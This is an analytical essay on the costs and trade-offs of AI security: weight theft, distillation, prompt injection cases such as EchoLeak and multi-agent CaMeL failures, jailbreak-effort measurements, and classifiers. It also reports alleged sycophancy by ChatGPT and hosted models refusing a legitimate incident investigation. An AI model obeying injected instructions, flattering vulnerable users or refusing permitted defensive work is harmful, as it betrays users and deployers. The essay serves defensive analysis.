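Pairing makes sense if the two standards are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is strong. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it recommends that developers show that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Both are routes to the same harm, so blocking one does little if the other is open.

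In the theft formula, too, each kind of protection makes the other more valuable, but the effect is lopsided. Cutting r by a dollar saves 1 − q dollars, so guarding the weights better, with q falling from 10 to 1 per cent, raises that saving only from 90 to 99 cents. Cutting q by one percentage point saves (H − r)/100, which depends much more on r. With H at $1,000 million, the point is worth $9.95 million if r is $5 million, but only $1 million if r is $900 million, because a theft adds little when people can already get almost everything they want through the interface. A developer with poor safeguards against misuse therefore has reason to improve them before paying for SL4, while one with somewhat exposed weights has little reason to hold back on its filters. Against an attacker who compares the routes and takes the easier one, the two standards are more strongly complementary, as in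 the weakest-link case.

The companies don't make these complements equal, and they don't have to. For misuse of weapons knowledge, Google recommends only security level 2+, partly because the people who would gain most from the model's help are not the kind who could carry out a sophisticated theft. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but expects automated defences to limit the damage after a leak, which is an argument about H. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build stronger ones. It doesn't go higher, arguing that the speed-up comes from models built into a company's workflows and that the weights alone are worth less.

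OpenAI's risk-specific guidelines for its self-improvement threshold call only for security controls, to prepare for models that could accelerate AI research much further. Using a model to do AI research isn't misuse, so there is no obvious request for a filter to block.

The three companies' stated security levels are also a poor basis for ranking them, because similar-sounding levels cover different things. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2. Google gives insider-risk teams and background checks as examples. Anthropic's ASL-3 sounds higher, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. OpenAI does not use RAND's scale in its framework. It says its practices align with general standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP,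 which were not written specifically to prevent the theft of model weights.

For the highest thresholds, the companies distinguish more carefully between what the industry should do and what they will do themselves. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, but its own plan for that point is to complete ambitious security research projects, not to reach SL4. Google recommends level 4 and stresses that the whole field must adopt it, because its security levels do little for society if competitors with equally capable models ignore them. Neither company asks for SL5, although Anthropic wants developers to show, by the time AI can automate AI research, that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no security level for "Critical" capabilities but requires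 the company to halt development until it has specified adequate standards.

Astra later became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. OpenAI's September 2026 account of the safeguards names malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as the two pathways to severe harm it had to cover. It doesn't include theft of the weights, even though the company had announced stronger weight protection less than four weeks before. The protections may well be good, but OpenAI didn't present them as part of its case for releasing the model.

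### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The questions come from an authorised user, or from many accounts that look like authorised users, so SL5 protection of the weights would not prevent this. The new model is usually an imperfect copy, but it runs without the original developer's classifiers and monitoring, and its builder decides what it refuses.

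Anthropic's security standard once included a commitment on distillation. Anthropic dropped it for its less capable models in October 2024, explaining that they had not reached dangerous thresholds but that distillation remained a concern for stronger ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents distillation as both a safety issue and a commercial one. OpenAI combats it with model training, safeguards on individual requests and answers, detection of coordinated campaigns, and enforcement against the accounts involved.

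OpenAI particularly emphasizes protecting exact reasoning traces, the working that a model produces on the way to an answer. A student model trained on traces sees the steps as well as the result, so it learns more from each question. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that security researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw let the researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Fixing such a flaw is part of system security because it lies in the service around the model, but stronger protection for the weight files would not have prevented it.

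Distillation adds a term to the formula. If d is the chance that someone produces a dangerous distilled copy in a year without a theft, and D the harm in such a year, expected harm becomes

qH + (1 − q)(dD + (1 − d)r).

If the developer with good filters has already cut the chance of theft from 10 to 1 per cent, its expected harm without distillation would be about $15 million. With d at 20 per cent and D at $300 million, the expected harm rises to $73 million. Halving q again would save less than $5 million, while halving d would save $29 million. The figures for d and D are guesses, and D could be much lower if dangerous abilities don't transfer well through ordinary answers. But a developer that keeps moving up RAND's levels without examining its interface could reach a point where reducing distillation would prevent more harm than further reducing theft.

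Defences against distillation have drawbacks. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to check an answer, and limits on heavy use affect the best customers first. Refusals and classifiers help without adding further drawbacks, since a model that declines a dangerous question gives the distiller nothing to copy on that subject. These safeguards become much less effective once someone has the weights, but a distiller still has to get past them with every request.

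## Integrations and permissions: limiting what a manipulated model can do

Even a model that is never copied can do harm if it has access to mail, files or a payment service, because an outsider who manipulates it can use that access. Without tools, the retailer's assistant can at worst write something wrong, such as a promise of a refund the customer isn't owed, and a member of staff still has to act on it. If application code carries out the assistant's requests, it can pay that refund without any staff involvement.

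The loss then depends on two factors besides the number of attacks. If attackers make n attempts a year, each attempt manipulates the model with probability p, and the model's permissions then allow an average damage of D, the retailer should expect to lose

n × p × D.

Halving p reduces the loss as much as halving D, but the retailer knows much more about D because it sets D itself, through limits such as a maximum refund. It can only estimate p, and that estimate may become wrong as soon as someone finds a better wording for the attack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends planning for the worst case, in which a prompt injection lets an attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the model's tools.

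### EchoLeak

In 2025 Aim Security found a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the attack, describes it as the first real "zero-click" prompt injection, one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything, against a product in use.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into steps. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, collected other internal data and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known use against customers.

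The model failed by treating a stranger's email as a command, and the application failed by giving the same assistant both internal documents and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication "the lethal trifecta", a term from the title of a post listed in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Removing any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak, but an office assistant that can't read incoming mail or internal documents is of little use. Few employees would miss an assistant's ability to send requests to unknown addresses.

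The deployer can't always block that route itself. A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers might not have detected it. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, the company's surest protection was not to connect Gmail.

### Training and filtering

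One response to prompt injection is to lower p by working on the model or putting filters around it. The developers of many such defences have published near-zero success rates for attackers, usually because they tested on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attackers to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some attackers were programs that revised each attempt based on the last result, and others were people, including more than 500 who entered an online competition.

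Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Attacks from the fixed list had succeeded against one specially trained model 2 per cent of the time, but the success rate rose to 96 per cent when the attacker adapted. The most resistant of four filters let through 71 per cent of attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

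Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results show that none of the 12 defences can be treated as a guarantee. The results are much less informative about how far a filter would reduce the retailer's losses to ordinary fraudsters, and the researchers acknowledge that filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

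Developers' own figures have improved since then, though they vary with the setting. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose more than fourfold, to 78.6 per cent, by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 per cent. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts would have been enough to reach 99 per cent, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the testers tried.

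In June Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 then did better. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Attackers also failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but 129 failures are compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2 per cent, and real attackers can invent scenarios that the test did not include.

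### The comparison with database injection

Willison called the attack "prompt injection" because it resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases that use the query language SQL. Suppose a web page asks for a visitor's name and the program behind it pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database reveal or delete records. The program can prevent this by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

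David C argues that this cure has no counterpart inside a language model. A database handles commands and data differently, so a program can keep them apart. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Training it to favour instructions over data, or marking which passages are data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view a language model is "inherently confusable". The Decoder notes that OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

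People who expect training to suffice can accept all this and still argue that a model needs no formal boundary if attacks almost never work. Their main evidence is the falling success rates. They can also point out that the trained defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned from fixed collections of attacks. In image recognition, training has produced real robustness when developers searched for new attacks during training, at least against the kinds of attack they searched for.

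Training may also reduce usefulness less than restrictions do. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports results for a small Llama model on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a common test in which agents do office work while reading material that may contain hidden instructions. Further training cut the attackers' success rate from 4.2 to 0.9 per cent and raised the share of tasks the model completed under attack from 25 to 32 per cent. The attacks were fixed, however, so the result is open to the objection that Nasr and colleagues raise against other trained defences.

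Willison rejects the idea that a very low attack success rate is enough. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1 per cent that gets through. His argument is stronger when attackers get more attempts (n) or each success does more damage (D). Someone who can make 200 independent attempts without consequence, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That is intolerable if one success exports the whole customer database, but perhaps acceptable if it yields a $38 refund. The retailer can also make repeated attempts riskier for attackers. David C expects them to need several tries to refine an attack, so a burst of failed tool calls may expose them before they succeed.

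### CaMeL step by step

The other response accepts that someone may manipulate the model and limits what the model can then do. David C wants designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that work the same way every time. He cites CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", as among the first major designs of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the retailer used CaMeL, and the kettle customer asked for a refund to her own card if the delivery note recorded any damage.

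1. *Planning.* A "privileged" model sees the customer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the delivery note. It writes a short program that finds the order, fetches the note, asks whether the note records damage and, if so, makes the refund.
2. *Reading.* A second, "quarantined" model reads the note. It has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, in this case yes or no. The privileged model never sees the note, so a dishonest courier's instructions can't add a step to the program.
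3. *Tagging.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with where the value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
4. *Checking.* Before each use of a tool, a policy written by the retailer examines the tool, the values passed to it and their tags, then allows or denies the action. The policy for refunds could require a card number that comes from the payment records.

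Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that, with the split alone, an attacker who can't change the steps may still change the data. If the program took the card number from the delivery note, the courier could substitute his own card without altering the plan. The tags and checks are meant to catch such substitutions.

The courier still has some influence. If he writes that the kettle was intact, the quarantined model answers no and the customer gets nothing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, where untrusted data can select among the steps already in the plan but can't add new ones. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. That makes sense for an employee's own assistant, but the retailer's assistant serves strangers, and CaMeL doesn't protect against a customer who lies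 or jailbreaks the assistant.

### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo tasks in its early tests, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues later compared it with undefended agents on professional tasks divided among several agents. Adding CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

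In return, CaMeL cut the average success rate of prompt injection from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent in a version of AgentDojo that the researchers adapted for groups of agents. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models. The success rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL made it less useful and no safer. The attacks were not adaptive, and the researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of general robustness. Still, the results suggest that model robustness and restrictions are partly substitutes, so a deployer gains less from giving up about a seventh of a model's tasks when the model already resists attacks well.

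Other tests found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a looser design that lets the model react to each result as it arrives, completed 59, and attacks rarely succeeded. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions for every tool to get reasonable results, and differences in this kind of preparation may explain some of the difference between the tests' results.

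Running two models also takes more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of this design for agents that operate a screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Attackers could still mislead it with fake cookie banners. Comparing the judgements of several models raised token use to 6.57 times the undefended agent's without solving the problem.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents running CaMeL, in which one read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated the other two. An instruction hidden in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, and the coordinator's program pasted it into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details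 to an outsider. When the researchers made agents pass data to one another separately from instructions, no attack in their tests succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points. This fix applies the principle of a parameterised query between models, because nobody can apply it inside a model.

Some of the lost usefulness is deliberate. In a summary quoted by Willison, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) say their designs for safer agents explicitly prevent the agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Tallam and Miller think CaMeL loses more usefulness than necessary because it treats all untrusted data as equally risky by default. They would allow reading after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own files, and keep strict checks and human approval for payments and outgoing mail. David C relays a simpler rule that a model should have only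 a person's privileges while it is processing material from that person. An assistant reading a courier's note could then update a delivery status, for example, but could not issue refunds.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Permissions also determine how much damage can occur when nobody manipulates a model. Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, powers AI chatbots on many corporate websites. To pass on what visitors say, it connects to a customer's other systems, often the sales database Salesforce, using OAuth tokens, which let one service access another without a password.

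In August 2025 thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Google said the thefts began no later than 8 August, continued until at least 18 August and did not involve any flaw in Salesforce itself. On 20 August Salesloft told customers to renew the connection between its Drift product and Salesforce, but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the thieves were looking for more credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) adds that they went after tokens for Drift's other connections, including email.

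A chatbot that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the thieves, because they did not need to talk to it. CaMeL would not have helped either, because its checks run in the interpreter, and someone who presents a stolen token directly to Salesforce bypasses them. Limits that the receiving service enforces would still apply. If a chatbot's token can add new sales contacts but not read old ones, neither a thief nor a manipulated model can use it to copy the customer list.

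Where a limit is enforced therefore matters as much as its size. The retailer's refund service can hold a manipulated assistant to small refunds, but a thief with the retailer's payment key would bypass that service and send orders directly to the payment company. To cover both routes, the retailer would have to ask the payment company to enforce the limit too.

### Halving the manipulation rate or capping refunds

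The retailer in the first section expected to lose $900,000 a year to people who manipulate its assistant into giving false refunds. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success brings in $900 because the refund service has no limit yet. Halving the success rate would save $450,000 a year. At the earlier price of $10,000 for each 3 per cent cut in the remaining losses, that reduction would cost about $230,000.

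A cap of $100 on automatic refunds would reduce the fraud to at most $100,000, a saving of $800,000. The cap costs almost nothing to code, but honest customers owed more than $100 would have to wait for a member of staff. Say the retailer makes 200,000 honest refunds a year, and each one that goes to staff costs $7 in wages and lost business. The best cap depends on how many honest refunds exceed it.

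| Cap | Honest refunds sent to staff | Cost of sending them | Fraud losses | Total | Total with half the manipulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| $300 | 6,000 | $42,000 | $300,000 | $342,000 | $192,000 |
| $100 | 30,000 | $210,000 | $100,000 | $310,000 | $260,000 |
| $50 | 80,000 | $560,000 | $50,000 | $610,000 | $585,000 |

The retailer should start with the $100 cap, which lowers the total by $590,000. Halving the manipulation rate after that saves only $50,000 if the cap stays at $100. But a more robust model also makes a higher cap affordable. At half the manipulation rate, the best cap in the table is $300, and the total falls from $310,000 to $192,000. More than half of that $118,000 gain comes from raising the cap, which lets another 24,000 honest customers get their money immediately.

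At $230,000, the robustness work is still not worth buying. It would be worth buying if each delayed refund cost the retailer more than about $63, because strict caps would then be too expensive to keep. A shop probably doesn't lose that much when a customer waits a day, but a company might if its customers pay for an agent that acts immediately, such as one that rebooks travellers after a cancelled flight.

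The table assumes that fraudsters don't respond to the cap. If they made three times as many attempts to make up for smaller refunds, losses under the $100 cap would rise to $300,000, and losses under the $300 cap would be even higher. A daily limit on total automatic refunds would stop this, but a fraudster could then use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting. A limit per customer avoids that problem as long as opening new accounts is difficult.

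The cap's protection also depends on how carefully staff review the larger refunds. Thirty thousand of these a year is about 115 per working day, and Willison worries that people who constantly have to approve things start saying yes to everything. If the retailer's staff did that, a fraudster could get a $900 refund just by asking for it.

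## Harms that system security does not prevent

Refund caps and staff reviews work because the assistant has to use a tool before any money moves. But a model can also cause harm through text alone, for example by giving a user working advice on making a weapon or by agreeing with a frightened man that his neighbours are plotting against him. Spending more on most forms of system security, such as passwords, patches and weight security, does not reduce the expected loss from these harms.

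### Misuse by people who are allowed in

Someone who wants a model's help with a serious crime can usually open an account and ask. How much the model helps depends on the model and the crime, and the best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's late-2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without scientific training wrote plans for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. A feasible plan is far from a weapon, but AISI also found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

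AISI measures safeguards by how much effort it takes to defeat them. Its testers pose as attackers and record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. When AISI tested the biological misuse safeguards of two systems released six months apart, this time rose from 10 minutes for the first system to more than 7 hours for the second. The first jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the second system required a new jailbreak. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

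How much protection seven hours provides depends on who is attacking. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a serious crime, 300 of them would keep trying for ten minutes, and only 20 have the skill and patience for seven hours. Safeguards that raise the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours then cut the number who succeed from 300 to 20. Harm probably falls by a smaller proportion, because those 20 are also the most likely to be able to use the answer. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did. But the seven hours covers only the first discovery. If the finder publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can use it without repeating that work until the developer fixes it.

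Progress is also uneven across types of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who cites the 5-hour figure has given very little evidence of protection against fraud or cyberattacks.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that models' scores on a standard science test explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, a developer can't expect its next model to be more robust just because it is more capable, but work on defences can make it more robust.

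The cost of finding a jailbreak varies similarly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates that an attacker using the same tools would need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models, if one exists. Finding one for Grok 4.5 that covered cyberattacks alone cost $24. The announcement argues that any developer could close most of this gap, since every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against.

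AISI's series of measurements may not continue. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models.

An attacker may also need many answers. OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-5.6 treats repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps as a greater concern than a single dangerous reply, and says frequent refusals or bans would create "meaningful friction" for such work. If a project needs 20 answers and each request carries a 10 per cent chance of a ban, only about 12 per cent of users get all 20 on one account. This calculation fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because whatever gets one request past the filter will probably get the others past it too. That is a good reason to measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, as well as the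 share of single requests that get past the filter.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented attempt to make attacks harder is a set of filters from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, which pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The filters added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. Anthropic's researchers later said this had limited the filters' use.

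Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. They first built an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the reply together with the question that prompted it. This worked better but used more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, which screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

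The probe also improved accuracy. Combining it with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, and its scores were less correlated with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Yang's rules and AI judges complemented each other similarly, though here both parts are model-level safeguards.

For each version, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a language model judged it at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model. A jailbreak that worked on more than five of the eight questions was "high-risk".

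| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The one high-risk jailbreak worked only partly and took its finder 30 hours. Dividing total effort by successes, as *TRACE* does, gives 1,736 hours for that partial jailbreak. This is a better estimate than 30 hours for an attacker, who can't know in advance whether he will be the one to find it quickly.

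The evidence that the final version is more robust than the original is weaker than it looks in the table. At the original's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If finds are independent, one or none would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time at that rate. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments along the way. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

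The fall in cost is much clearer. The final version adds less than 1 per cent to running costs, assuming the original design in this comparison added the same 23 per cent as the one from 2025. Refusals fell by less than the headline figures of 0.38 and 0.05 per cent imply, because Anthropic's newer build of the original design already refused only 0.073 per cent. Still, a developer who rejected such filters as too expensive in 2025 would have to recalculate. In the earlier examples, a unit of model effort cost four times as much as a unit of system effort, and a ratio like that can change within a year.

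A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. They find this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the score less. AISI's universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

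### Harm without an attacker

Most people harmed by a chatbot's answers are probably not trying to get around its safeguards. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They say it can then reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states are seeking penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

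Arizona also claims that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the states accuse ChatGPT of helping users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. That accusation concerns misuse, but the ones about delusions and medical advice do not depend on the user intending harm.

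OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", but conceded that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model for younger users, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are weak evidence about the allegations, which concern a minority of users who may spend far longer than the average.

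The claims are still allegations. But if they are even partly right, neither better server security nor robustness in the strict sense would have prevented the harm, because a man who asks ChatGPT whether his neighbours are watching him isn't attempting a jailbreak. The useful measure for this kind of harm is how often ordinary conversations go wrong, which doesn't depend on how many resources an attacker needs.

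Even a very low rate of bad conversations can matter when so many people use the product. AISI found that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. If a million vulnerable people each had 50 such conversations a year and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be 5,000 bad conversations a year. Halving the rate would avoid 2,500 of them.

Some of OpenAI's measures work outside the model. Parental controls limit what an account can do, much as permissions do, and break reminders are a feature of the app. These may help a family that sets them up, but they don't change the reply to an adult who asks about his neighbours. To change that reply, OpenAI has to train the model differently or filter its answers. Training the model to be less agreeable could reduce use of the product, if the states are right that agreeableness keeps people using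 it. The training may also be hard to test, since AISI reports that the way a user phrases a question affects how much a model flatters.

### When the user can turn to another model

The main argument against spending heavily on refusals is that safety across the industry is a weakest-link problem, because a criminal who compares models pays only the price of the cheapest one that can do the job. If all four models on the AI Security Leaderboard were equally useful to him, he would pay $58, even if another developer raised its model's price from $14,000 to $28,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this argument but notes that someone who has to try several models may give up or attract the attention of security staff.

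The argument is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can do what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are published. When AISI tested two such models, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, but AISI got past the refusals simply by asking again.

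How well open-weight models can substitute for closed ones depends on how far behind they are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a model from seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old at the time.

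Other testers, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 almost level with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These skills are narrower than carrying out a long attack, and AISI's longer tests are probably closer to what a criminal needs. AISI also warns that GLM-5.2's progress doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later in July, AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading closed models.

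Price doesn't deter refused users from switching models, because anyone with some technical skill can now get the abilities of last winter's models for less than they cost at the time. At the developers' list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The reply is that delaying criminals' access to a dangerous ability by a few months is worthwhile. AISI calls the time between when defenders learn of the ability and when criminals can use it an "adaptation buffer". During that time, companies with access to the best closed models can look for and patch their own flaws. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* think this may still give defenders an advantage over attackers who rely on open models.

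Suppose a new ability would let criminals do $10 million of damage in its first month, and that defenders, who start work as soon as the leading model appears, reduce the monthly damage by 10 per cent each month. Without safeguards, the damage over two years comes to $92 million. If safeguards hold until an open model catches up six months later, it comes to $45 million, so they prevent about half the damage even though everyone gets the ability in the end. A four-month delay would avoid $34 million and a seven-month delay $52 million. These figures assume that the safeguards hold completely during the delay, which no system AISI has tested would do. The developer's safeguards would prevent less damage as the delay shrank, and none if open models had the ability from the start.

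An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the United States should outlaw open models that fail safety assessments. Most users get such models through a site like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and a US ban could reach both. The article admits that a ban would not reach foreign companies and data centres. A ban also would not recall copies that people already have, but it might stop people who give up easily.

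Developers of open models can also filter the training data, which is one of the safeguards that might still work after a model's weights are stolen. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective for open models that work with proteins, but that its effects may not last if the models are trained further.

The substitution argument is much weaker for harm without an attacker. People who get bad medical advice from ChatGPT weren't looking for bad advice, and most would not have turned to another model for it. A better answer from ChatGPT helps them, whatever other models might have told them.

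### What refusals cost defenders

Refusals also stop people with good reasons for asking. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

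Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours a job that would normally take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

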